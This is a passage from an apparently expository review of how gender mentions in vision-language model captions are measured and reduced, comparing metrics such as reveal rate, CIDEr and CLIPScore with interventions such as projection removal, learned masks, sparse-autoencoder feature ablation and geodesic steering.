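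Pronouns may explain part of this. A long description can say "person" once and "he" five times, so a judge that counts every "he" will find many gendered words even if the text has few gendered nouns. The problem is smaller in a ten-word caption, but it can still occur, as in "a person with his dog".

You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026), in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, work with text-only models and measure gendered terms as a share of all words:

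$$R_g = \frac{c_g}{w_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $c_g$ is the number of terms from category $g$ (masculine, feminine or neutral) and $w_{\text{total}}$ is the number of words in the text. Multiplying by 100 gives terms per hundred words. The three separate shares show what happened to the masculine words. If steering turns "man" into "woman", the feminine share rises. If it deletes the person, the masculine share falls without a rise in the neutral share.

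The disadvantage is that extra neutral words lower the share. "A man riding a dirt bike on a beach" has one masculine term in nine words, or 11 per hundred. Adding "with waves in the background" lowers the figure to 7, although the caption is as gendered as before. When captions vary in length, a study should therefore give the number of terms per caption as well as the share, as You and colleagues do.

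The lists from You and colleagues are much longer than those of Khayatan and colleagues, with 139 masculine, 127 feminine and 112 neutral terms, including pronouns, plurals, family members and occupations. They cover "his", "son", "father" and "people" but, like the shorter lists, omit "skier" and "tennis player". No list will contain every English noun for a person. Longer lists also introduce errors. These class "host" and "patron" as masculine, so "patrons in a restaurant" would count as a mention of men.

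Two people read 200 of the rewritten sentences without knowing which method had produced them. They largely agreed on gender, with one judging that 99 percent of the sentences had the intended form and the other 94 percent. They agreed less on meaning, which one reader thought was preserved in every sentence and the other in only 86 percent. People checking steered captions would probably also disagree about meaning, at least for changes like "a man" to "a skier".

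For one-sentence captions, the reveal rate of Xiang and colleagues may be the most practical basic measure. It records only whether a caption mentions gender, so repetition can't inflate it. It also needs no list of neutral words, so "skier" doesn't have to be listed, though "his" and "son" must still be on the gendered list. Xiang and colleagues also calculate the rate separately for photographs of men and of women, which would answer the question about the 632 conversions.

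They split the error rate in the same way and use the difference between the two groups as their measure of bias. Jung, Jang and Wang (2024), in *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, combine the overall error rate and that difference in one number:

$$MR_C = \sqrt{MR_O^2 + (MR_F - MR_M)^2}$$

$MR_O$ is the share of all captions with the wrong gender, and $MR_F$ and $MR_M$ are the shares for women and men. If a model is wrong about 3 percent of each group, the combined score is 3. If it is wrong about 6 percent of women and no men, the overall rate in a balanced set is still 3 percent, but the combined score rises to 6.7. A model that always writes "person" would get a perfect zero on both the error rate and the combined score.

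### Why quality scores fall when a caption becomes neutral

These counts don't measure the quality of the rest of the caption, for which researchers usually use CIDEr. But CIDEr compares a caption's word sequences with those in human captions, so it can penalize a neutral word as if it were a mistake.

Suppose the human caption is "a man riding a dirt bike on a beach" and the steered model writes the same sentence with "person". The human caption contains 30 sequences of one to four words, and seven of them no longer match: the word itself, two pairs, two sequences of three words and two of four. "Man" is common in COCO, so CIDEr gives the single word little weight, but longer sequences such as "man riding a dirt" are rarer, so losing them lowers the score more. The score falls less if some of the photograph's other human captions use "person".

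Qiu and colleagues give an example of how much one word can change a caption's CIDEr score. Against the reference "a photo of a woman who is a doctor", the caption "a woman who is a doctor" scores 0.61, and "a man who is a doctor" scores 0.33. They didn't test "a person who is a doctor", but it should score about as low as the "man" caption because it would lose exactly the same matches with the reference. The two scores could still differ slightly because "man" and "person" aren't equally common.

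A lower CIDEr score after gender steering may therefore mean only that the model wrote "person" where people wrote "man", or it may mean that the captions got worse. In their colour, place and sentiment experiments, Khayatan and colleagues expected some decline because the new style departs from the human captions. They attribute only the steep drop at high steering strengths to poor text.

Jung and colleagues avoid much of the problem by scoring each caption against both the original human caption and a neutral version of it, then keeping the higher score. They use METEOR, which measures word overlap but also counts synonyms as matches, and SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations that two captions mention. The same method would work with CIDEr.

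With this remedy, "a person riding a dirt bike" loses no points, while "a woman riding a dirt bike" still loses points if the rider is a man. Taking the higher of two scores can raise a caption's score but never lower it, so the unsteered captions must be scored the same way or the comparison will favour steering. The remedy also fails for "skier", which appears in one of Jung and colleagues' example captions, unless one of the references contains the word.

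### Gender bias in the scores themselves

Another option is CLIPScore, which needs no human captions. It uses CLIP to measure how well a caption matches the image, so a gendered human caption can't lower the score. But CLIP has learned its own associations between gender and activities.

Qiu and colleagues tested caption metrics for gender bias on 92,049 images covering 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 objects. For each image they wrote one caption with the right gender and one with the wrong gender, and checked which scored higher. They called a metric biased on a concept if the right caption scored higher significantly more often for one gender than for the other. By that definition, CLIPScore was biased on 55 percent of the concepts. It was more accurate for women on "necklace" and "makeup artist", and more accurate for men on "miner" and "basketball".

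CIDEr and four other scores based on human captions showed no bias in the test. But the reference captions in the test always had the right gender, so a caption that repeated the reference's gender word was bound to score higher. If a COCO annotator guessed "man" for a hooded figure in the snow, CIDEr would reward a caption that made the same guess.

Bias in a score can affect which model looks better. When Qiu and colleagues corrected the wrong gender words in FIBER's captions for their images, the uncorrected version still had the higher CLIPScore in 54 percent of cases. When they trained FIBER to maximise CLIPScore, its gender error rate on those images rose from 6.3 to 6.8 percent, a small but statistically significant increase.

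Their solution is to add CLIPScore and CIDEr together. The sum showed no gender bias in their test and agreed with human ratings better than either score alone. But for neutral captions this brings back the original problem, since CIDEr would lower a caption's score for using "person" where the human captions use "man" or "woman".

It remains unclear whether CLIPScore penalises neutral words. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) credits Qiu and colleagues with showing that CLIPScore may reward gendered language even when it is inappropriate, but their main test compared only "man" with "woman". CLIPScore could plausibly score "a woman" higher than "a person" for a clear portrait, where the more specific word also fits the image, but testing this would need a separate experiment.

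Gender bias can also change while quality scores stay stable. Xiang and colleagues placed example captions of only men or only women in the prompt, which shifted models' gender errors in one direction. CLIPScore and BLEU-4, another overlap score, barely changed. Unchanged quality scores after steering are therefore evidence about the captions in general, but provide very little evidence about gender.

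### What a fuller test would report

The basic measurement would be the reveal rate before and after steering, reported separately for photographs of men, photographs of women, and photographs that leave gender unclear. The last group can be easily approximated in COCO by taking the photographs where none of the human captions names a gender. If steering lowers the reveal rate for that group and hardly changes it for photographs where gender is clear, even people who want captions to keep visible gender could call it an improvement.

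The results should report gender errors both as a share of all captions, which is the usual measure, and as a share of the captions that still mention gender. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 captions of single people, 900 mention gender before steering, 18 of them wrongly. After steering, 200 mention gender, 10 of them wrongly. Errors have fallen from 1.8 to 1.0 percent of all captions, but risen from 2 to 5 percent of the captions that mention gender, so a reader who sees "a woman" in a caption has less reason to trust it than before.

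A conversion count would still be useful if it were broken down by what replaced each gendered word: a general word such as "person", a role such as "skier", another gendered word or nothing at all. The breakdown should also include changes from neutral to gendered words. Several people should read a random sample of the captions without knowing which are steered, because word lists will miss some cases in every category.

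An evaluation of caption quality should score both the steered and unsteered captions against the original human captions and against gender-neutral versions of them. If the steered captions score lower than the unsteered ones only against the originals, the drop comes mainly from the gendered words.

The whole test also needs repeating with different k-means starting points and, as Parekh and colleagues did, with a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. Some uses of "man" may be so close to "person" in probability that adding any vector of that length would change them, and those conversions shouldn't count as evidence for the gender direction.

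## What other changes inside a model reduce mentions of gender?

Coarse and fine-grained steering add a vector that leads from gendered captions to neutral ones. Other researchers have tried deleting a gender direction from the activations, filtering gender out of the image, switching off features that respond to men or women, and rotating the image's activations. All report less bias, but some count gendered words, while others measure whether image search favours one gender or whether a model gives the same answers about men and women. A method can therefore make search results or answers more equal without reducing the number of gendered words in captions.

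### Deleting a direction

Ratzlaff and colleagues use projection removal, $h' = h - (h \cdot a)\,a$, to delete a direction $a$ that represents talk about gender. Unlike adding a vector, this removes the activation's whole component along $a$, however large it is. In the earlier two-dimensional example of coarse steering, the first number measures how strongly the model leans toward a gendered word, and the activation (2, 1) gives "man" a score of 2.2 and "person" −1.8. If $a$ is (1, 0), removal changes this activation to (0, 1), and both words score 0.2. The activation (3.5, 1), which still produced "man" after steering at full strength, also becomes (0, 1).

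Removal doesn't require choosing a steering strength. But it only deletes the preference for "man" without adding one for "person", which leaves the two words level, so the rest of the activation determines which one the model picks. Removal also deletes an existing preference for "person". At the neutral average, (−1.2, 0.7), "person" scores 1.34 and "man" scores −1.06. Removal makes the two words level here also, so it could in principle make a neutral caption gendered.

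Ratzlaff and colleagues obtain $a$ in two ways. The first, PAR (Protected Attribute Removal), uses a dataset. According to their supplement, they generated 256 synthetic images of people and paired each with the question "What is the gender of the person in the image". They recorded the activations at layer 18 and subtracted the average for 256 ordinary images and instructions that don't involve gender or similar attributes. They then delete this one direction, $a$, at every layer of the language model.

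The two groups of examples differ in more than gender. One has generated close-up portraits, each with a short question and a short answer, while the other has ordinary images with varied instructions. The direction may therefore reflect image type and answer length as well as gender.

The second method, PARzero, avoids this problem because it compares an image only with a slightly altered version of itself. The program asks the model about gender and records the activation at layer 18. It then changes the image tokens $u$ a little, so that words on a list of gender terms become more likely, and records the activation again:

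$$u' = u + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_u L), \qquad a = h(u') - h(u)$$

The gradient $\nabla_u L$ shows, for each number in the image tokens, whether raising it would raise or lower $L$. The method uses only the sign, so every number moves up or down by the same small amount $\epsilon$. Ratzlaff and colleagues describe $L$ as comparing the model's word scores with a copy in which the listed words score higher. Their printed formula instead lowers the scores of all the other words, but in both versions the listed words gain relative to the rest. The program scales $a$ to length one and removes it at every layer, as in PAR. PARzero needs no example images, but it must compute a gradient for every new image.

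### What happened to mentions of gender

The tests used LLaVA-1.5 and Llama-3.2-Vision with three image sets. SocialCounterfactuals contains synthetic pictures that are nearly identical except for attributes such as gender and race. FACET contains photographs with expert labels, and DA-COCO is a subset of COCO with demographic labels. The prompts asked for a detailed description, a story, a character's backstory, a self-description by the person shown, or five keywords. The models produced 1,820,904 responses, including those from the experiments on race, age and body type.

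The comparison also covers two ways of asking a model to debias itself. In reprompting, the model writes a response and then rewrites it without bias. In the explanation method, it first lists the biases in its original response and then corrects them. The table gives gender mentions per 1,000 responses, so "bias" here means mentioning gender at all, correctly or not.

| Model and count | Images | Unsteered | PAR | PARzero | Reprompting | Explanation |
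|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, word pairs | SocialCounterfactuals | 358 | 483 | 343 | 708 | 1,351 |
| LLaVA-1.5, word pairs | FACET | 439 | 282 | 421 | 759 | 1,639 |
| LLaVA-1.5, word pairs | DA-COCO | 617 | 537 | 598 | 275 | 197 |
| Llama-3.2, word pairs | SocialCounterfactuals | 233 | 130 | 190 | 211 | 196 |
| Llama-3.2, word pairs | FACET | 329 | 120 | 337 | 357 | 352 |
| Llama-3.2, word pairs | DA-COCO | 607 | 329 | 670 | 856 | 1,663 |
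| LLaVA-1.5, GPT-4o | SocialCounterfactuals | 1,103 | 842 | 945 | 933 | 962 |
| LLaVA-1.5, GPT-4o | FACET | 1,095 | 949 | 1,117 | 1,475 | 1,072 |
| LLaVA-1.5, GPT-4o | DA-COCO | 2,689 | 2,269 | 2,672 | 2,639 | 2,521 |
| Llama-3.2, GPT-4o | SocialCounterfactuals | 1,641 | 1,564 | 1,312 | 961 | 694 |
| Llama-3.2, GPT-4o | FACET | 2,169 | 2,800 | 1,872 | 961 | 694 |
| Llama-3.2, GPT-4o | DA-COCO | 3,396 | 3,589 | 3,801 | 1,180 | 488 |

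Neither PAR nor PARzero comes close to removing gender from the text. PAR lowered nine of the twelve counts and raised three. PARzero lowered eight, but often by very little. In LLaVA, five of the six counts changed by less than 5 percent under PARzero.

PAR worked much better for race than for gender. By GPT-4o's count, race mentions fell by 56 to 95 percent across the two models and three image sets. For gender, the change ranged from a 24 percent fall to a 29 percent rise. English may explain much of this difference, because a model can omit race by leaving out an adjective, but to omit gender it has to replace every "he" and "she" as well as the gendered nouns. The examples given to GPT-4o show that pronouns count as mentions.

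Asking the models to debias themselves raised eight of the twelve word-pair counts. In LLaVA's responses to the synthetic images, the explanation method nearly quadrupled the count. A model that has just listed its own gender biases may well keep talking about gender, although Ratzlaff and colleagues don't examine this.

GPT-4o's counts support almost the opposite conclusion. Only one of the twelve rose, and the explanation method cut Llama's gender mentions on DA-COCO by 86 percent, far more than PAR did anywhere. Llama's figures for SocialCounterfactuals and FACET are identical under both prompting methods, probably because of a copying error, so they may be unreliable. Even without them, the table doesn't support a general claim that projection removal beats prompting. Ratzlaff and colleagues suggest that Llama's extensive chat training helps it write what the GPT-4o judge accepts, and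 they suspect it is harder to steer because it combines image and text information at many layers.

Human labels could help decide between the two counts. An earlier article on the same method, *Debiasing Large Vision-Language Models by Ablating Protected Attribute Representations* (Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues, 2024), used such labels to correct the automatic counts for race on DA-COCO. The corrected estimate was a fall of 62 percent, plus or minus 29 points. No one has published a corrected estimate for gender.

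### Did removal damage the responses?

Ratzlaff and colleagues looked at occupations first, because a person's job is often worth mentioning. When they used PAR to remove gender, LLaVA named the labelled occupation 17 percent less often on the synthetic images and 4.5 percent less often on FACET. Llama named it 15 percent less often on the synthetic images but 39 percent more often on FACET. PARzero changed the text very little, so it isn't surprising that its changes stayed within about 7 percent.

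They also asked both models directly for the person's occupation and scored how similar the answer was to the label. PAR made almost no difference to LLaVA's score (0.474 before, 0.477 after) and slightly improved Llama's (0.504 to 0.517), while PARzero lowered Llama's to 0.464. LLaVA with PAR apparently still recognised occupations but mentioned them less often when not asked about them. Its captions therefore lose useful information, since nobody asks a follow-up question when reading a caption.

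The remaining checks cover race only. One compared how often negative text appeared for different racial groups. PAR narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest group from 20 to 14 negative responses per 1,000 in LLaVA, and from 41 to 29 in Llama. PARzero narrowed it to 11 in LLaVA but widened it to 49 in Llama.

In the other check, GPT-4o judged whether LLaVA's descriptions matched the images. For synthetic images, it accepted 70.5 percent of the unsteered descriptions and 71.8 percent of the steered ones. For DA-COCO, it accepted 64.5 percent of the unsteered and 64.3 percent of the steered. The earlier article reports exactly the same percentages for a race direction based on about 1,000 examples. The later version used 256 different examples, so the check was probably run on an older version of PAR. We therefore don't know whether removing the gender direction makes descriptions less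 accurate overall.

A published pair of responses suggests that PARzero could change details other than gender. Asked to speak as the person in a photograph, unsteered LLaVA described a sunburnt young man in a white shirt on a boat. The PARzero version described "a tan-skinned person" in a black tank top and blue shorts. It left out the person's gender but also changed the clothes, so at least one of the descriptions must be wrong about what the person is wearing.

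### Filtering the image before the model writes

Projection removal leaves the captioner to find its own replacement for "man". Yang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Masking Latent Gender Knowledge for Debiasing Image Captioning*, trained a filter that learns the replacement. They worked with BLIP, an older captioning model in which an image encoder passes a row of vectors to a text decoder. Their "mask" is a square table of numbers, $\theta$, which multiplies each image vector $e$ on the way:

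$$\hat{e} = \theta e$$

Training changes only $\theta$ and leaves BLIP's own weights fixed. It makes BLIP more likely to produce the ordinary words in the human captions. For a gendered word such as "girl", it makes BLIP less likely to produce that word and more likely to produce replacements such as "child" and "kid". Yang and colleagues also added neutral rewrites of the gendered captions to the training set. The mask starts as the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and a penalty limits unnecessary movement away from it. Training took six hours on eight graphics processors.

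Yang and colleagues write that the mask replaced more than 99 percent of gender words in COCO captions, but their table suggests a somewhat lower figure. The masking ratio is 0.207 for the mask and 0.218 for a program that replaces every listed gender word in BLIP's finished captions. If both ratios have the same denominator, the mask replaced about 95 percent as many words as the program did. This is still a large effect on the outcome that matters for neutral captions.

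The other score, bias amplification, measures how strongly the captions link gender with objects, compared with the training captions. It fell from −0.239 for BLIP to −0.619 with the mask and −0.620 with word replacement. But captions can't link gender with objects if they hardly mention it, so this score adds little information beyond the count of gendered words.

The mask lowered BLIP's CIDEr score (multiplied by 100) from 136.7 to 131.3, and from 132.3 to 123.0 on images with people. Some of that loss comes from writing "person" where the human captions have "man". Word replacement, which changes nothing else in the caption, lowered the score on images with people much further, to 109.6. The mask must therefore have made other changes that brought the captions closer to the human ones. Yang and colleagues give an example where replacement produced the redundant phrase "little child", while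 the mask dropped "little" and described the field in more detail. Training on COCO captions probably also helped.

The mask needed training with both a reversed adjustment to discourage gender words such as "man" and neutral rewrites as examples of what to write instead. Without the rewrites, the masking ratio fell to 0.186 and CIDEr to 94.5. With the rewrites but without the reversed adjustment, the captions stayed good (CIDEr 126.7), but the masking ratio was only 0.148. Suppressing gender words more strongly raised the ratio to 0.229 but ruined the captions (CIDEr 48.7).

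Yang and colleagues can also weaken the mask by blending it with the identity matrix. At a quarter of full strength, the mask removed some gender words without lowering caption quality. They acknowledge that it may hide other information along with gender. They tested it only on BLIP.

### Switching off gender features

A mask mixes all the numbers in an image vector, so nobody can easily tell what it has learned to hide. An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, try to make the edit readable with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features and then reconstructs the activation from them. Their method, DeBiasLens, works in four steps:

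1. They train the autoencoder on the output of an image or text encoder. For images they mostly use FairFace, a collection of faces. This step needs no gender labels.
2. They use labelled faces to look for features that are active for nearly all women but not for nearly all men, and the reverse. From each group they select the feature with the highest average activity.
3. While the model runs, they set the selected features to zero and reconstruct the activation from the rest.
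4. They blend the reconstruction $\hat{v}$ with the original activation $v$, because the autoencoder also loses information that has nothing to do with gender.

The blend is a weighted average,

$$v' = m\hat{v} + (1 - m)v$$

where $m$ is 0.6 in most of their experiments.

None of the tests involves writing captions. The first is image retrieval with CLIP, which ranks photographs by how well they match a text such as "A photo of a CEO". Max Skew measures how far the top 1,000 results depart from an even split between men and women. In its usual definition, a score of 33.5 means that one gender takes about 70 percent of the places, and 21.5 means about 62 percent. For occupations, editing the image encoder lowered the skew from 33.5 to 21.5, and editing the text encoder lowered it to 16.2. For activities, editing the image encoder did not lower the skew (19.8 before, 20.0 after).

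In the second test, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2 answer yes-or-no questions about whether a pictured person has a certain occupation, trait or skill. The score is the share of questions on which the rate of "yes" differs significantly between photographs of men and of women. It fell by 40 to 50 percent in InternVL2 and from 0.62 to 0.50 in LLaVA. The test doesn't measure gendered wording in captions, so a model could answer alike for men and women and still write "a man" or "a woman" in every caption.

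As a control in the retrieval tests, An and colleagues also switched off randomly chosen features in CLIP's image encoder. This reduced gender skew almost as much as switching off the gender features. With the usual blend, skew was 14.1 for the random features and 13.9 for the gender features. With the full reconstruction, it was 10.6 and 10.5. The unedited encoder had a skew of about 19 in a similar experiment, so nearly all of the improvement came from passing the activation through the autoencoder.

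The selected features did affect other attributes. Switching off race features lowered racial skew from 57.6 to 43.5 compared with random ones, and switching off age features lowered age skew from 90.1 to 72.7. Gender features in the text encoder also had a more specific effect. But in LLaVA and InternVL2, the edit is made in the image encoder, where the evidence for gender features is weakest.

In the supplement to *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, a classifier correctly identified gender from 95.9 percent of the original activations, 95.2 percent of the blended ones and 92.7 percent of the full reconstructions. A captioner that receives these activations has almost all the information it needs to choose between "man" and "woman", so DeBiasLens may have little effect on gendered words, though someone would have to count them to find out.

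The damage depends on how much of the autoencoder's reconstruction is blended in. At a blend of 0.6, LLaVA's total score on MME, a test of general image understanding, rose slightly from 1,440 to 1,454, but it fell to 1,152 with the full reconstruction. InternVL2's total fell from 2,184 to 2,095 at 0.6 and to 1,963 with the full reconstruction, with most of the loss in its reasoning score. CLIP's accuracy on ten easy image classes fell from 99.5 to 59.1 percent when the full reconstruction replaced the output of its image encoder. The autoencoder was trained on faces, and that training did not require it to reconstruct anything else. An and colleagues also tried giving the gender features negative values, which cut InternVL2's perception score by two thirds.

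### Rotating the image tokens

Deleting part of an activation also makes it shorter. Setting the first number of (3, 4) to zero gives (0, 4), which reduces the length from 5 to 4. This change in length may affect later layers, as may the missing information. *GGSS* (Geodesic-Gated Spherical Steering; Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the length fixed by rotating the vector instead, so that (3, 4) moves toward (0, 5). A geodesic is the shortest path between two points on a sphere.

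They find the directions to remove with 480 edited photographs of faces. Each original photograph has versions with two genders and five races, and everything else stays the same, so clothing, scene and distance don't contribute to the difference. For each version, they average the image tokens at the end of the connector and scale the result to length one. The directions to remove are the main ways these averages differ between versions of the same person, one for gender and four for race.

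For a new image, the program handles each token separately. It computes a target $q$, which is the token's direction $p$ without the demographic part, and rotates $p$ toward $q$:

$$p' = \frac{\sin((1-\beta)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,p + \frac{\sin(\beta\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,q, \qquad \beta = \alpha g$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $p$ and $q$. If $\beta$ is 0, nothing changes, and if it is 1, the token reaches the target. The program then restores the token's original length. The steering strength α is the same for all tokens, but the gate $g$ depends on how much demographic signal the token carries:

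$$g = 0.3 + 0.7 \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-5z}}$$

Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the token's signal is above or below the median of the edited photographs. A token at the median gets 65 percent of the full rotation, a token one standard deviation above it gets nearly all of the rotation, and a token one standard deviation below gets about 30 percent. This scaling is meant to edit tokens for faces or clothing and leave the background mostly unchanged.

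The gate is less selective in practice because Sun and colleagues set it using averages over whole images, and single tokens tend to have a stronger signal than those averages. In Qwen3-VL, 72 percent of tokens had a gate above 0.9, and 14 percent had one below 0.4.

Two of the three bias tests concern race. One compares the model's answers about salary and education, and in the other the model picks which of two versions of the same person earns more. In the only gender test, the model is given photographs of nurses and doctors and has to name the occupation. The score is the difference in how often it answers "nurse" for men and for women. The next table compares GGSS with a simpler variant that uses the same directions and preserves length, but has no gate and removes the demographic part directly.

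| Model | Unsteered gap | GGSS | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 0.425 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 0.600 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.625 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.400 | 0.175 | 0.150 |

The reductions are large, but the gate contributed nothing to them. It did help in a test of racial bias on Qwen3-VL, where the method reduced bias by 84 percent with the gate and 62 percent without it. Preserving length mattered mainly in Pixtral, the largest model. There, versions that let the length change lost about six points on MMStar, a test of general ability with images, while length-preserving versions scored close to the original model. In the three smaller models, Sun and colleagues found no significant difference in bias reduction between versions that preserved length and those that didn't.

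The absolute reductions are probably somewhat overstated, since Sun and colleagues chose the steering strength on the same tests they report. When they chose it on half of the people and tested it on the other half, the average reduction over the bias tests was 27 to 34 percent for Pixtral, compared with 55 percent in the main results. Average bias still fell in every model.

The gap also doesn't measure whether the answers are right. A model that called everyone a nurse would have a gap of zero. Sun and colleagues report that general ability stayed intact, with MMStar accuracy within 0.6 points of the original in all four models. But when they asked Qwen3-VL for the gender of people in face photographs, accuracy fell from 97.5 percent to 42.5 percent at the strength used in the main results.

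Weaker steering doesn't avoid this trade-off for gender. At a strength of 0.5, the model still recognised gender in 96.3 percent of cases, but the nurse/doctor gap fell by only 6 percent. The trade-off was milder for race, where the same strength produced a 55 percent reduction in the salary and education test while race recognition fell from 80 to 76 percent. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that strong steering ends up removing the attribute, and advise using less steering, or none, where a task legitimately needs that information.

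A captioning model that loses the ability to recognise gender may write "a person", which is the intended result. But it may also use whatever word is most common in its training captions and call a woman "a man". The nurse/doctor test can't detect this error.

### Which results can be compared?

The mask is most comparable to the fine-grained steering of Khayatan and colleagues, because both change gendered words in short captions of COCO photographs. The mask removed about 95 percent of what full word replacement removed, while fine-grained steering converted between 32 and 80 percent of the listed terms, depending on the model. However, the word lists and models differ, and the mask was trained for hours on COCO captions with neutral versions to imitate, whereas fine-grained steering needed only a few hundred examples and no training.

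The results for PAR and fine-grained steering are only loosely comparable. Both groups tested LLaVA-1.5 on COCO photographs, where PAR lowered gender mentions by 13 percent in the word-pair count and 16 percent in GPT-4o's count. But PAR had the harder task, because stories and self-descriptions contain more pronouns than short captions. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same short captions and report the reveal rate for each.

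If PAR still did worse there, a likely reason would be that it has no neutral target. PAR only deletes a direction, whereas Khayatan and colleagues steer toward activations from neutral captions, and the mask is trained on neutral rewrites. Training the mask without those rewrites removed fewer gender words and made the captions much worse, which supports this explanation. It could be tested in LLaVA by deleting the gender direction and then adding a fixed step toward the neutral average.

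DeBiasLens and GGSS can't be included in this comparison until someone counts the gendered words in their captions. Their results so far suggest different outcomes. DeBiasLens leaves gender almost fully readable in the activations, so its captions may mention gender about as often as before. GGSS at full strength may well lower the reveal rate, but a larger share of the remaining mentions could be wrong.

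## What else changes in a steered caption?

All of these methods edit numbers that the model also uses for the rest of the caption, so steering toward "person" can also change the caption's description of the scene. In the supplement to their article, Khayatan and colleagues show how the model captions each of three photographs without steering, with coarse steering and with fine-grained steering.

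One unsteered caption reads "a man in a red jacket is skiing down a snowy hill". Coarse steering changes "man" to "skier" and leaves the rest alone. Fine-grained steering makes the same change, but also drops the jacket and adds "with trees in the background" at the end. In a second caption, a boy in pajamas is playing a video game on a television. Coarse steering has no effect on it, while fine-grained steering changes it to a child playing on a Nintendo Wii. The last caption describes a woman in a white and blue shirt lying on the floor with a tennis racket beside her. Both methods shorten it, but coarse steering keeps the word "woman", while fine-grained steering replaces it with "tennis player".

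| Unsteered caption | Steering | Replaced | Dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man skiing | coarse | man → skier | – | – |
| man skiing | fine-grained | man → skier | red jacket | trees |
| boy playing a video game | coarse | – | – | – |
| boy playing a video game | fine-grained | boy → child | pajamas, television | Nintendo Wii |
| woman with a tennis racket | coarse | – | shirt, "next to her" | – |
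| woman with a tennis racket | fine-grained | woman → tennis player | shirt, "next to her" | – |

Fine-grained steering removed the mention of clothing from all three captions. Coarse steering removed it from one, where it also failed to replace the gendered word. Steering may remove clothing because people describe clothes mainly when a figure is close enough to see well, which is also when they tend to write "man" or "woman". If so, captions with "person" would mention clothing less and scenery more.

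The two pairs in the main article show fewer side effects. "A man riding a dirt bike on a beach" changes only in the word "man", and a young boy with curly hair becomes a child with curly hair. But Khayatan and colleagues chose all five examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often captions lose details. Counting clothing words before and after steering would be an easy way to check whether the pattern holds more widely.

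### Is the new detail true?

We can't tell from the wording alone whether there were trees behind the skier. If there were, the steered caption just mentions a different true detail, but if the slope was bare, the trees are an error. Dropping the jacket makes the caption less informative but not false. The television and the Wii are probably both real, since a Wii needs a screen.

COCO's annotations can help check only some of the details added to a caption. If one of the human captions mentions trees, that detail is very likely correct, but its absence from all of them is only weak evidence that it's wrong, because people leave out most of what they see. COCO's object labels cover 80 kinds of object, including televisions but not trees or game consoles, so somebody has to look at the photograph to check many added details.

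*Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026) includes such a check for DARES, a steering method meant to reduce hallucination. The unsteered caption of a living room mentioned a dining table, a potted plant and a clock that the image didn't support. The steered caption left them out and described a red curtain and framed pictures on the brick wall, which are visible. Steering can therefore make a caption's details more accurate, but DARES was built to do this, and the way a gender vector is built doesn't favour true details over false ones.

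Khayatan and colleagues report no quality or accuracy scores for their gender test. Their results table gives only the conversion counts and the two sample pairs. The best available evidence of damage to the captions is indirect and comes from their tests of steering toward other targets.

### Captions and answers in the other steering tests

Khayatan and colleagues also steered LLaVA's captions toward places, colours and sentiments, at strength 1 as in the gender test. They then counted how many captions contained each kind of word.

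| Steered toward | Captions with a place | Captions with a colour | Captions with a sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 430 | 1,309 | 2 |
| places | 796 | 1,077 | 1 |
| colours | 488 | 2,561 | 1 |
| sentiments | 393 | 1,040 | 48 |

Steering toward places produced 366 more captions that mention a place but 232 fewer that mention a colour. The skier's caption changed in a similar way, gaining a background and losing the red jacket. Steering toward sentiments produced only 46 more captions that mention a sentiment and 269 fewer that mention a colour. The loss of colours was unintended in both cases. A short caption has room for only a few details, so a vector that makes one kind more likely will often displace another.

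Steering also changes the facts in some of the sample captions. One photograph's caption had two adult elephants holding a baby elephant before steering toward sentiments and two baby elephants playfully fighting afterwards, so at least one version is probably wrong.

As the strength rose above 1, the captions contained more and more target-style words, but CIDEr dropped sharply and some captions only repeated one or two words. The scale of the plots runs to 60,000 style words. If the plots cover the usual 3,000 captions, that would be about 20 style words per caption, roughly twice the length of an ordinary COCO caption.

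The most direct test of side effects used questions about images. A vector pointing from "yes" answers to "no" answers was applied to every question, including those that call for other answers, such as a number, a colour or an object. Ideally, the answers to those questions would stay the same.

| Model | Layer | Accuracy on "number" questions | Accuracy on "other" questions | Answers of the yes/no type |
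|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | last | 58.47% → 56.82% | 71.10% → 68.99% | 1,861 → 1,884 |
| Idefics2 | 25 | 62.57% → 61.47% | 73.77% → 62.24% | 1,851 → 2,362 |
| Qwen2-VL-Instruct | 23 | 77.31% → 58.37% | 74.67% → 40.83% | 1,861 → 3,034 |

LLaVA's accuracy on "other" questions fell by only about two points, but Qwen2-VL-Instruct's fell by 34. Qwen2-VL-Instruct gave 1,173 more yes/no answers than before, so it must have answered many questions like "what color is the airplane?" with "yes" or "no". Khayatan and colleagues write that accuracy on the other answer types "changes slightly", which is true of LLaVA but not of Qwen2-VL-Instruct's 34-point drop.

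The count of intended changes doesn't show the problem. For Qwen2-VL-Instruct, "yes" fell by 900 and "no" rose by 901, which looks like an almost perfect exchange. Those figures probably cover only the yes/no questions, since they don't include the extra answers. A count of gender conversions would also leave out unintended changes.

Steering Qwen2-VL-Instruct from "1" to "3" hardly changed its accuracy on "other" questions (74.15 percent), so the damage depends on the vector as well as the model, and possibly on the layer. LLaVA was steered at its last layer, where steering is close to adding a fixed amount to the scores of certain words. Raising the score of "no" will rarely put it ahead of "red" when the question is about a colour. The other two models were steered at earlier layers, where later layers can still carry the change into other parts of the answer. Caption steering in LLaVA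 worked best at layer 20, so LLaVA's good result at the last layer is weak evidence that steering captions is safe.

There are few independent tests. Sivakumar and colleagues found that the fine-grained method often returned empty strings when they compared it with their own method, SteerVLM, on captions. But they derived the vectors from a whole steering prompt instead of a single word such as "man", so the same failure may not occur when replacing gendered words.

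### Why a gender vector can remove a jacket

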